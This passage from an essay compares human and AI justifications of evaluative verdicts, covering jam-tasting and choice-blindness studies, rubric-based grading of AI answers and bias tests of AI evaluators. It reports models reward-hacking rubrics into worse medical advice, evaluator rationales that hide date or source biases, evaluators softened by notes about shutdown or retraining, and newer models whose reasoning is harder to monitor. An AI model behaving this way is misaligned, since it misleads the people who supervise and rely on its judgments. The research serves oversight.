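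The students' written reasons closely matched their ratings, so this isn't quite a case of people misreporting what moved them. A student who wrote that she loved a jam's fruitiness went on to rate it highly. Newell and Shanks suspect that some students were just trying to look consistent, but the simplest reading is that the students came to judge by the reasons they had written down. Their justifications would then meet the condition of operation, and the problem would be that they had replaced good grounds they couldn't state with poorer ones they could.

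The students may also have relied on whatever they could remember, because most of them gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams. In a preliminary version, five students wrote about each jam straight after tasting it and agreed with the experts more, but five people are too few to prove anything. The result also depends on the experts being right about the jam. If a student realizes on reflection that she likes chunky jam, and her rating then differs from the experts', she hasn't obviously made a mistake.

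Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) point out that a change of attitude after reflection needn't be for the worse, since the new attitude might be better informed. But they argue that it can have bad effects, because people often form satisfactory preferences without analysing their reasons, and they found that people who did analyse them were later less satisfied with what they chose. These changes of attitude seem to occur mainly when people know little about what they are judging. That may be why having to explain a preference between two written answers appears to make people more careful, while explaining a preference between jams made their ratings worse, since most people can describe what is wrong with a paragraph better than what is wrong with a jam.

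The jam study doesn't support the popular advice to stop thinking and trust the unconscious. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis reported that 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who spent that time thinking about the cars. Many researchers failed to repeat the result. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated.

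### Defending the jam one turned down

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) got people to defend choices they hadn't made. At a supermarket stall in Lund, Sweden, 180 shoppers tried two jams and two teas and chose one of each. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, so it held both varieties. After each choice, the shopper tried the chosen variety again and explained why she preferred it. For either the jam or the tea, the experimenter had secretly turned the jars over, so she was defending the one she had turned down.

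Shoppers detected 33.3% of the switches with jam and 32.2% with tea. These generous counts include people who claimed at the end to have noticed something and people who only remarked that the taste or smell seemed different. About 14% objected on the spot. Even on the generous count, fewer than half noticed a switch between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Shoppers who missed a switch were as confident in their choice as those who had received what they chose, and found the two samples just as easy to tell apart. Shoppers who knew they would take the chosen product home were no better at noticing switches. With tea, they detected 19.6%, compared with 46.3% for the others.

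Hall and colleagues didn't analyse the shoppers' reasons, so the study doesn't establish how many were false of the jam they had first chosen. The same group's earlier experiment with photographs of faces, from 2005, gives clearer evidence. People detected at most 26% of the switches, and some explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have led them to choose a face without any.

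Even so, such a person may know what she likes about the face in front of her. A shopper who praises the bitterness of grapefruit jam may be enjoying it as she speaks. The bitterness could then be what moved her to judge, just now, that this jam is good, even though it is no guide to why she chose as she did a minute earlier. She mistakes two verdicts for one. It would be rash to extend these findings to choices that matter more to people, and Hall and colleagues admit that nobody would fail to notice a switched bride or groom.

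### Familiar paintings and bad ones

Liking for art may have causes that critics never mention. People tend to like things more after meeting them repeatedly, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. Cutting (2003) investigated whether this effect helps explain the fame of certain Impressionist paintings. He found that adults tended to prefer the pictures that books had reproduced more often, while children showed no such preference. The adults' preferences didn't depend on whether they recognised the pictures, or on how complex or typical the pictures were.

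Publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often, in which case the adults may have been responding to merit. To test this, Cutting varied exposure himself by briefly showing lesser-known Impressionist paintings to a class of undergraduates. The extra exposure increased the students' preference for those paintings. He concluded that exposure helps maintain the canon, the set of works that people generally regard as great. If so, a museum visitor who says she loves a Renoir for its light may love it partly because she has often seen it reproduced.

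But all of Cutting's paintings were arguably good, and repeated viewing may have given people more chances to see that. Aaron Meskin and colleagues at the University of Leeds tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013). They repeatedly showed students pictures by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more the students saw of the Kinkades, the less they liked them, but they showed no such decline for Millais. Exposure alone can't explain this difference. Seeing a painting again seems to help people notice its merits or flaws.

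If that is right, exposure can make people like a painting by helping them see reasons to like it. The calendars may have taught the museum visitor to notice the light in the Renoir, and if so, she isn't mistaken when she says she loves the painting for its light. But Meskin's experiment compares only two painters, and it doesn't show that the increase Cutting found came from people noticing merits. Familiarity by itself could make good paintings more likeable without doing the same for bad ones.

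### Human reasons as a standard

None of these experiments gives us grounds to doubt the careers adviser who says that A is better because it catches the wrong company name. The error is conspicuous, and catching it is an obvious reason to prefer A. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to explain their verdicts correctly in such cases. People mostly fail to do so when the options hardly differ, when the qualities are hard to put into words, or when the real influence is one that nobody would think of mentioning, such as the order of the options. Their stated reasons are therefore least reliable about the influences that an investigator of bias would most like to find.

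Agreement among people is weaker evidence than it seems. If twenty readers say that the passage about the crib makes Updike's scene more moving, they may all be drawing on the same common-sense theory of what moves readers, since people who had never read the passage said the same. To find out whether the passage has that effect, someone has to compare how readers respond to the scene with and without it.

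Whether a stated reason must be the one that moved the judge depends on what we want it for. The applicant can act on the adviser's reason and correct the company's name, even if the adviser preferred A only because it came first. The lawyer's proof is just as useful to the court. But if the applicant wants to predict which replies this adviser will recommend, or to learn to judge advice as he does, a reason that played no part in his verdict will mislead her, however good it is. The same holds when developers test an AI evaluator by changing the feature it cites, or train one on reasons that people have written. Those reasons can be an excellent guide to what makes answers good but a poor record of how the people who wrote them decided.

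## Can the standards for a good answer be written down as rules?

The careers adviser who prefers Reply A because it points out the wrong company name is relying on a feature that other replies can have or lack. Someone could list that feature along with whatever else makes advice on a cover letter good, and use the list to score replies the adviser never reads. AI developers do this on a large scale with rubrics, and their results are some evidence about generalism. If the quality of an answer depends on general principles, a careful rubric should keep scoring the better answer higher as the questions change. A particularist expects it to eventually score a worse answer higher. The evidence is limited, because when a rubric fails, the person who wrote it may have missed a principle.

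### From criteria to a score

Scoring an answer by a rubric usually takes four steps:

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't.
2. The author gives each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault.
3. An AI evaluator reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total available.

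Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the last step as

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where each w is a weight and each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary answer key is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer is correct. Rubrics can help even when there is a key. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in a mathematical solution that happens to reach the right result.

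Here is a rubric for the cover letter, with invented weights. Reply C is the one that consists of three sentences of empty praise.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the wrong company name | 5 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Points out that the main experience is buried | 3 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Is under 100 words | 2 | Met | Not met | Met |
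| Encourages the applicant | 2 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Score | 12 available | 10 (0.83) | 2 (0.17) | 4 (0.33) |

A ranks first, as nearly everyone would agree it should. But C ranks above B only because it is shorter, since brevity adds to the sum wherever it occurs, which some atomists would accept.

Now suppose the applicant sent the letter last week. She is in the waiting room before her interview and asks for a few kind words about the letter to steady her nerves. A still scores 0.83, but B is now the better reply because A would alarm her about a mistake she can no longer correct. The author could repair the first criterion by adding "if she can still correct it", which turns it into a hedged principle. But the interviewer may bring up the mistake, in which case she would be better off knowing about it, so the author would need to add another condition.

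### A new rubric for every question

The author could instead write a new rubric for each request. OpenAI did this in HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, which it published in May 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the test has 5,000 conversations on seven themes, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation, and a GPT-4 model marks which ones an answer meets.

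Physicians don't always agree about whether an answer meets a criterion, so a model can't be expected to agree with all of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared three newer models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that accounts for errors in both directions. These scores are within the range that HealthBench and a similar test had reported for agreement between human graders. So a good model can apply a rubric about as consistently as people do, but this doesn't show whether the rubric lists the right things.

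Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a small model. For each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. In one comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained on such rubrics scored 35.9%, while one trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. A third model, trained on ratings by an evaluator that saw a reference answer but no rubric, scored 31.7%, so much of the gain may have come from the reference answers.

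Gunjal and colleagues' other comparisons bear more directly on generalism. Using one fixed list of criteria for every question, such as "response is concise", worked less well than using a separate rubric for each question, because the fixed list missed what each question required. An evaluator that read all the criteria and then gave one overall rating did better than the weighted sum, which they say "can be brittle". Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional didn't hurt the results (38.8% without the labels, 37.2% with them).

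It is less clear whether a criterion for a single question is still a general standard. One of the rubrics, for a question about a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic, requires the answer to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A particularist could call this a record of someone's judgment about one patient. A generalist could reply that it follows from a general rule and the facts about the patient. The rubric mentions such a rule, which is to correct only part of the deficit at first because correcting it too fast is dangerous. The generalist seems right about this case. It is harder to see what rule "the narrator's silence in the last scene should feel like forgiveness" would follow from, though it might be an excellent criterion for one story.

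The bicarbonate criterion is also general, because it applies to every answer to the question, including ones nobody has written yet, whereas a principle about "paintings just like *Broadway Boogie Woogie*" covers only one painting. Using a separate rubric for each question therefore means accepting that what matters varies between questions. But an evaluator that adds up weights still treats each criterion as counting for the same amount whatever else the answer contains.

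That assumption can fail badly. In the published example, an answer earns 5 points for the full-deficit formula, 5 for the safe dose and 3 for the patient's readings, and loses 1 for ignoring the risk of overcorrection. An answer that just says "about 150 units over four hours" gets 5 points. An answer that correctly calculates the full deficit of 780 units, cites the readings and recommends giving all 780 units in four hours might kill the patient, but it gets 7.

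Writing a good rubric still requires recognising good answers. The language model wrote less useful criteria without a reference answer to read, and the model trained on them scored 32.0% instead of 35.9%. The language model could also copy mistakes. One chemistry rubric gives 4 points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently because the question's writer had garbled "emulsifiers".

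### Scoring moral reasoning

Moral dilemmas are a hard case for rubrics because well-informed people reach opposite conclusions about them. *MoReBench* (2025) therefore scores a model's reasoning rather than its conclusion. It contains 1,000 scenarios, such as whether to force oneself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, with at least 20 criteria for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The 23,018 criteria have weights from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

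Two experts marking the same answers agreed well about which criteria were met (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Measured against the experts' marks, the AI evaluator chosen for the test had a macro-F1 score of at least 76 out of 100 in every category.

To check that the rubrics didn't favour one side, two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. Thirty cases are too few to exclude a small bias, but a large one seems unlikely. The models' reasoning did worst on criteria about how the considerations bear on one another, the part of moral thought that Ross left to judgment.

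The design fits Ross's view, because the criteria list what counts for or against an action but none of them determines which side wins. A particularist can accept the test too, since each set of criteria covers only one scenario. So experts can agree about many of the relevant reasons in a case without an overall principle, but the test can't show whether those reasons come from general principles.

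### Meeting the rubric with a poor answer

Training a model on a rubric shifts its answers towards whatever scores well, including anything the rubric's author didn't foresee. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised a small model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and the training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

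The proposed explanation is that a weighted sum lets a model make up for failing hard criteria by meeting easy ones. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct judgment about how urgent the case is, and is much easier to produce. This incentive was present before training. When the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

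The trained model's answers were four times as long, but cutting them by 42% made no difference. Changing how the criteria combined recovered a third of the loss. The experimenters kept the wording but sorted the criteria into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Their full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer says. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The ordinary rubric score also rose, to 35.0.

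These devices are familiar from moral philosophy. A failure clause is a disabler, and grouping makes each criterion count only when the others are present. The experiment also fits Berker's distinction between the reasons in a case and the function that combines them, since changing only the function improved the answers. It is therefore evidence against adding up fixed weights, but not against principles in general, because the improved rubric is also a set of written rules.

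Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways that training on a rubric can go wrong. In the first, the evaluator credits an answer with something it doesn't do, so the justification for the score fails the truth condition. In the second, the answer meets the criteria but is no better for it, so the justification is true but doesn't support the score.

They measured the first kind by the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with a weak evaluator, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. Both evaluators tended to give full credit to an answer that met half of a criterion, only implied what it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic.

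A stronger evaluator didn't fix the second kind. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a similar pattern within rubrics, where some aspects of quality steadily fall as the total score rises. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to drop a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

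Judges without rubrics are also fallible. In the science part of the *Scoring Higher* experiment, one such judge preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons, and another preferred it in 90%. The medical result is more convincing because both judges agreed with the physicians' criteria.

### Stories and essays

The evidence is mixed on whether rubrics do worst with creative writing, as Sibley's view would suggest. When the same experimenters trained a model on writing rubrics, both judges without rubrics preferred the trained model almost every time. Perhaps the untrained model wrote so badly that meeting elementary criteria was a real improvement. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that three human experts reviewed AI evaluators' work on a sample of 50 creative pieces and agreed with the rubric scores and main reasons in about 89% of the assessments. But people accept plausible explanations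 easily, so the figure might have been lower if the experts had scored the pieces before seeing the evaluators' assessments.

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) objects that a rubric scores the parts of a work separately even though they depend on each other. In a story, for example, the characters' psychology shapes what can plausibly happen. A rubric also fixes in advance what can count as a merit, but a good story may succeed in a way nobody anticipated. The first objection applies mainly to rubrics that add up weighted scores, and a more complicated rule might answer it. The second is harder to answer, because whoever writes the rubric can't list merits that haven't been invented yet.

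A total score can also hide what a rubric rewards. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three students of Korean literature mark 30 essays by a 16-part rubric. Essays by AI models averaged 72 points out of 100, while those by school students averaged 53. Spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for nearly half of the gap. The school students' essays came first or tied for first on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, though the markers agreed poorly on those criteria. The study included only six student essays, too few to establish who writes better, but it does show how much the result depended on the rubric's weighting. The rubric gave half of the points to expression, while the official Korean framework it was adapted from gives expression less than a quarter.

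Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to measure how much of quality can be put into words, in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts, from jokes and short stories to mathematical proofs, with records of which ones people had preferred, as shown by votes, publication or prizes. They predicted these preferences in two ways. In one, language models proposed criteria and marked which texts met them. In the other, a model learned directly from the texts and preferences, so it could pick up patterns that no criterion expressed. They also estimated how much the criteria they had failed to find would have improved the predictions.

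Spangher and colleagues estimate that written criteria can capture at least 85% of people's shared preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The remainder is what we would expect if good stories follow a pattern that is learnable but too complicated to write down, the possibility that Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument left open. However, Spangher and colleagues predicted what people rewarded, whether or not it deserved a reward, so some of the remainder could be prejudice or fashion. They say they have ruled out only some rival explanations and haven't proved that the remainder is tacit knowledge.

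*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, suggests that even in law, criteria fixed in advance may not fully capture how well an answer weighs considerations, shows judgment and persuades. It also warns that students who get feedback from a rubric may learn the rubric instead of the law.

### What developers have published about rules and judgment

Developers face the same choice when they describe how their finished models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, says that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore mostly prefers to rely on good values and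 judgment. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, and thinks rules make most sense when errors would be severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation.

The document also makes an argument based on how models learn. If Anthropic trained a model to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, the model might learn more generally to protect itself instead of helping people. If that is right, a bad rule can do harm well beyond the cases it covers.

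*Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, says that models should "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". This is not quite particularism, because Anthropic accepts general principles as standards, though it doubts that specific rules are good guides. Its account of helpfulness lists things to balance, including what the user asks for, what she is ultimately trying to achieve and her right to make her own decisions. A model that weighed these properly would mention the wrong company name even to an applicant who had asked only for a spelling check.

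OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules in its Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec has a few hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger number of defaults that they can. For instance, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to mock her. These defaults resemble the default reasons of moral philosophy, but setting one aside usually takes an instruction, not just an unusual feature of the case. For borderline cases, the Model Spec gives worked examples and lists of considerations to balance.

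OpenAI argues that even a sufficiently intelligent model would need detailed rules, because intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs between values to make, and because a bare instruction to "be helpful and safe" would give the public nothing specific to dispute. It concedes that some rules only make up for the weaknesses of current models. Earlier models, for example, had to be told to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, and later ones learned to do so in training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the August 2026 revision removed outdated guidance for older models. Such rules had stopped being useful, and dropping them didn't change what makes an answer good.

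The companies differ partly because they write for different readers. Anthropic addresses its document mainly to the model, which has to handle requests nobody foresaw. OpenAI writes mainly for people, who need to tell whether an answer breaks a rule, and it wants rules that two readers would apply in the same way. But Anthropic also keeps some absolute rules, and OpenAI doesn't expect explicit rules to cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

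Rules are also riskier when used to train models than when used to guide people. Väyrynen's point is that a rule can guide us well because it oversimplifies, but this assumes that we follow it in good faith. An adviser who knows that good replies are usually short won't send an empty one to satisfy the rule, but training on a score can push a model towards replies that follow the rule and aren't good. Still, a developer could reasonably require a model to point out the wrong company name in any cover letter. The rule would occasionally upset someone in a waiting room, but such cases are rare, the harm is small, and anyone can check whether the model complied. A rule that every reply must be under 100 words would be just as easy to check, but it would spoil far more replies.

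## Do an AI evaluator's stated reasons show what produced its verdict?

Giving an AI evaluator a good rubric doesn't ensure that it uses the rubric to decide. If it picks Reply A because of its position and then credits A with catching the wrong company name, reading the rationale won't reveal the fault. That takes an experiment, which is easier to run on a model than on a person because a model can judge the same two replies again with no memory of its first verdict, which a person would usually remember.

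### Moving a label from one answer to the other

The usual experiment adds a label that should make no difference. The evaluator reads two answers, followed by a note that the first dates from 2025 and the second from 1950. It picks the answer it judges better and gives a reason. The experimenter then swaps only the dates and runs the evaluator again. An evaluator that decides by content should pick the same answer both times. After many pairs, the experimenter can measure how much the label affected the verdicts and how often the stated reasons mentioned it.

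*The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) tested whether date and source labels affected the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and whether the models' rationales mentioned those labels. It used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative writing. Both models favoured work with the newer date. They also favoured work labelled as an expert's, followed by an ordinary person's, a language model's and an unknown source's. Their rationales hardly ever mentioned a label and credited the winner's content instead.

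*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same group, tested six models with six kinds of label: the source, the date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows how the date labels affected five of the models. The shift is the percentage of pairs in which the model chose the first answer when that answer was labelled 2025, minus the percentage when it was labelled 1950.

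| Evaluator | Shift, factual answers | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift, creative writing | Rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

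The sixth model, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted most on creative writing, by 71 points, and the dates never appeared in its stated reasons. These figures may understate the labels' influence, because shifts towards the older date cancel out shifts towards the newer one.

The gender and ethnicity labels had little effect on the choices. Gender moved them by 6 points at most, in no consistent direction, and no rationale mentioned it. Yet on factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales and Gemma 3 in 25%. So the presence or absence of a label in a rationale doesn't prove whether it influenced the choice. A rationale may even mention a label only to dismiss it.

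The instructions asked the models to explain briefly why the chosen answer was better, so omitting other influences on the verdict counts less against them than it might seem. A teacher who had to explain a low mark would likewise talk about the essay, even if a headache had made her harsher. But anyone who reads such an explanation as a record of how the decision was made will be misled.

### Why creative writing came out worse

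Across all the labels, Marioriyad and colleagues report an average shift of about 23 points for creative writing and 18 for factual answers. The rationales mentioned the label about 2% of the time for creative writing and 10% for factual answers. The researchers suggest that evaluators rely more on shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. That is plausible, since a factual error can settle which of two answers is better, while two competent stories may be so close in quality that a slight influence decides between them.

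Neither difference is as general as the averages suggest. The date labels had a larger effect on factual answers for all five models in the table. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, produced more than nine-tenths of the mentions of the labels on factual questions. The labels rarely appeared in the other four models' explanations for either kind of text.

The labels are also more relevant to scientific explanations than to stories. A reader who can't check an explanation has some reason to trust an expert's over a stranger's, and to worry that one from 1950 is out of date. An author's expertise is evidence that an explanation is accurate, though it doesn't make it accurate. A story is no better for having an educated author. Yet Qwen3's choices between stories moved 74 points towards the author labelled as educated, and only 13% of its rationales mentioned education, compared with 76% on factual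 questions.

One possible explanation is that the models write the sort of reasons that people usually give. People cite an author's expertise when they recommend an explanation, but seldom praise a story for its author's schooling. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people also explain themselves by giving the usual reasons. If the models do too, their stated reasons will be least informative when the real influence would sound worst.

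All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may be harder to sway with a label, but there is some evidence that their writing reveals less of their internal processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result comes from a test of evaluators, and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding anything. But when a model needs to write less to reach a verdict, its stated reasons can leave out more of what produced that verdict.

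### Telling the evaluator what its verdict will lead to

What happens to a model after an evaluation has no bearing on whether its answer was safe. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling AI evaluators about these consequences changes their verdicts anyway. Three evaluators judged the same 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four conditions. The answers ranged from sensible safety advice to openly harmful instructions. In three of the conditions, the evaluator's instructions included a different short note, saying that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

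The largest effect was on borderline answers, such as one that accurately describes which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the warnings. On one set of these, a version of DeepSeek-R1 rated 33.1% unsafe without a note and 23.3% unsafe with a note that high scores would lead to wider release. All three notes tended to make evaluators more lenient, although Gupta and colleagues had expected the one about wider release to make them stricter, because more people would be at risk.

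The consequences are the wrong kind of reason, but the verdicts they produce can still be right. The DeepSeek model also called 9.4% of the clearly safe answers in that set unsafe when there was no note, and 5.5% when the note threatened a shutdown. So the irrelevant note removed some false alarms as well as some correct warnings.

The overall effect is small. Gupta and colleagues report averages of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two sets of safety questions, but the averages calculated from their detailed results are lower, at about 2.7 points on one set and 0.5 on the other. They also didn't test a note of similar length about something harmless, such as the weather. Perhaps any passage headed "important context" would have made the evaluators more lenient. In that case the note caused the change, but not because the evaluators were responding to what would happen to the model under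 evaluation.

The DeepSeek model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search of 4,560 such passages found no mention of the consequences. This is surprising because the keywords included "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to appear sometimes in any discussion of dangerous chemicals. Someone should read a sample of the passages before relying on this result.

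### Making the evaluator fix its evidence first

If an evaluator chooses first and finds its reasons afterwards, reversing the order might help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared three procedures using 1,000 summaries and five small open models. In the first, the evaluator gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, it wrote notes on those four criteria, backed by quotations, then scored the summaries from the notes alone and could not change them.

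Most of the tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so the right verdict was a tie. Labels attributed one paraphrase to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. Tapwal and colleagues hid the labels, showed them, swapped them, or replaced them with impressive but empty badges. With the labels hidden, evaluators using the first procedure almost never called a tie, while those that had to commit to their evidence called one in 82% to 94% of cases.

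In another test, the evaluator judged a pair with the labels swapped and then learned the correct ones. Between 76% and 85% of the verdicts changed under the first two procedures, but only 5% to 22% changed when the evaluator had fixed its evidence. The labels' effect may be smaller than the difference in these rates, because swapped labels alone had barely changed the verdicts under the first procedure. The evaluators may have taken the correction as a hint to change their verdicts. An evaluator that has already called a tie also has less reason to change its verdict when it learns who wrote what. Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error.

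Asking for reasons wasn't enough by itself, and in one respect it made matters worse. When Tapwal and colleagues padded a summary with repetition or rewrote it in a more confident tone, verdicts shifted most under the second procedure, moving 8 to 14 points towards the altered summary, compared with 4 to 11 for the plain verdict and at most 2 for fixed evidence. Its list of criteria seems to have let the evaluators count padding as completeness and a confident tone as fluency.

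Restricting an evaluator to its written notes is meant to make those notes the actual basis of its verdict, so it doesn't reveal the reasons the evaluator would otherwise have had. Explaining their ratings of jam may have changed the students' reasons in the same way, and their ratings got worse. The notes can also be biased, because an evaluator that sees a label while writing them may look harder for faults in the summary it expects to be weaker. Hiding the label from the start is safer, but a developer can hide only the influences she already suspects.

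### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

An experiment that changes one label tests only one possible influence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that covers every consideration in a question. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. Over 100 trials it preferred the woman 74% of the time, often citing her problem-solving skills. When the experimenters swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and could cite her age and experience. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

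The general method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the considerations in a question, such as the applicants' ages, skills and genders.
2. It rewrites the question several times, changing or removing one consideration each time.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The effect of a consideration is how much the spread of answers changes when that consideration does.
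4. The experimenters count how often the explanations cite each consideration, and calculate the correlation between these rates and the effects.

A correlation near 1 means that the explanations mostly cite what matters most. Here is how it might look for an evaluator that compares Replies A and B, with invented figures and the share of changed verdicts as a simple measure of effect:

| What the experimenter changes | Verdicts that change | Rationales that cite it |
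|---|---|---|
| Whether A catches the wrong company name | 10% | 90% |
| How long A is | 60% | 20% |
| Which reply comes first | 40% | 0% |

The correlation is about −0.8, so this evaluator's rationales would mislead a supervisor who trusted them. The supervisor would expect the evaluator to reward careful reading, but it rewards brevity.

Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 medical questions. On the social bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and the ranges for the three models overlap widely.

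The pattern of omissions is more useful than the score. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. The GPT models nearly always answered that nobody could tell, and explained that the men's behaviour was ambiguous. But when the experimenters removed the references to wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, although his behaviour was just as ambiguous. The mention of income seems to have triggered their training to avoid stereotypes, and their explanations left this out. A supervisor might approve of that caution and still want to know about it, to predict what the models will do when a question doesn't mention income.

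In a medical case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was influenced most by the patient's mental state on arrival, which its explanations never mentioned. They always cited the patient's vital signs, which had much less effect.

Like any test that changes one thing at a time, the method has difficulty separating considerations that usually go together, such as age and experience. A large effect may also come from an enabler, which a rationale can fairly omit.

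### Unfaithful but sound, faithful but bad

An unfaithful rationale can still be a sound argument. The superstitious lawyer's proof was sound, although the cards had convinced him. A faithful rationale can also give a bad reason, as it would if Qwen3 preferred an essay because its author was labeled as educated, and the rationale cited that label. Despite the poor reason, the supervisor would then know that she should remove such labels.

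Soundness is enough for someone who wants to check or act on a single verdict. Faithfulness matters to a supervisor who will let the evaluator score 100,000 pairs that nobody reads, because she has to predict its verdicts on them. It also matters when a verdict has to be fair to the people it concerns. GPT-3.5 may have had a decent argument for the 26-year-old woman, but the man who lost to her could fairly object that he would probably have won if their genders had been swapped.

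A supervisor can assess soundness from the text alone, though it would be risky to leave this to another AI model. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean roughly what soundness means here. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each of 450 correct solutions to mathematical problems with an invalid one. Given the altered step and those before it, three models caught between 83% and 95% of the errors, but also rejected 10% to 30% of valid steps. Given the whole solution, they identified the exact step only 56% to 68% of the time, and they reported an error in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. They also overrated incomplete solutions, giving those with 70% of the middle steps missing about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

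A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound rationale. In *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026), models received a question and its correct answer and had to explain why the answer was right. Their explanations often failed to match reference reasoning, even on questions the models could answer correctly without help. Common problems included missing facts and faulty reasoning.

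### Looking inside the model

Changing features one by one can reveal only the influences that researchers think to test. Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. These might reveal an influence that nobody suspected, but people can't read them in their raw form.

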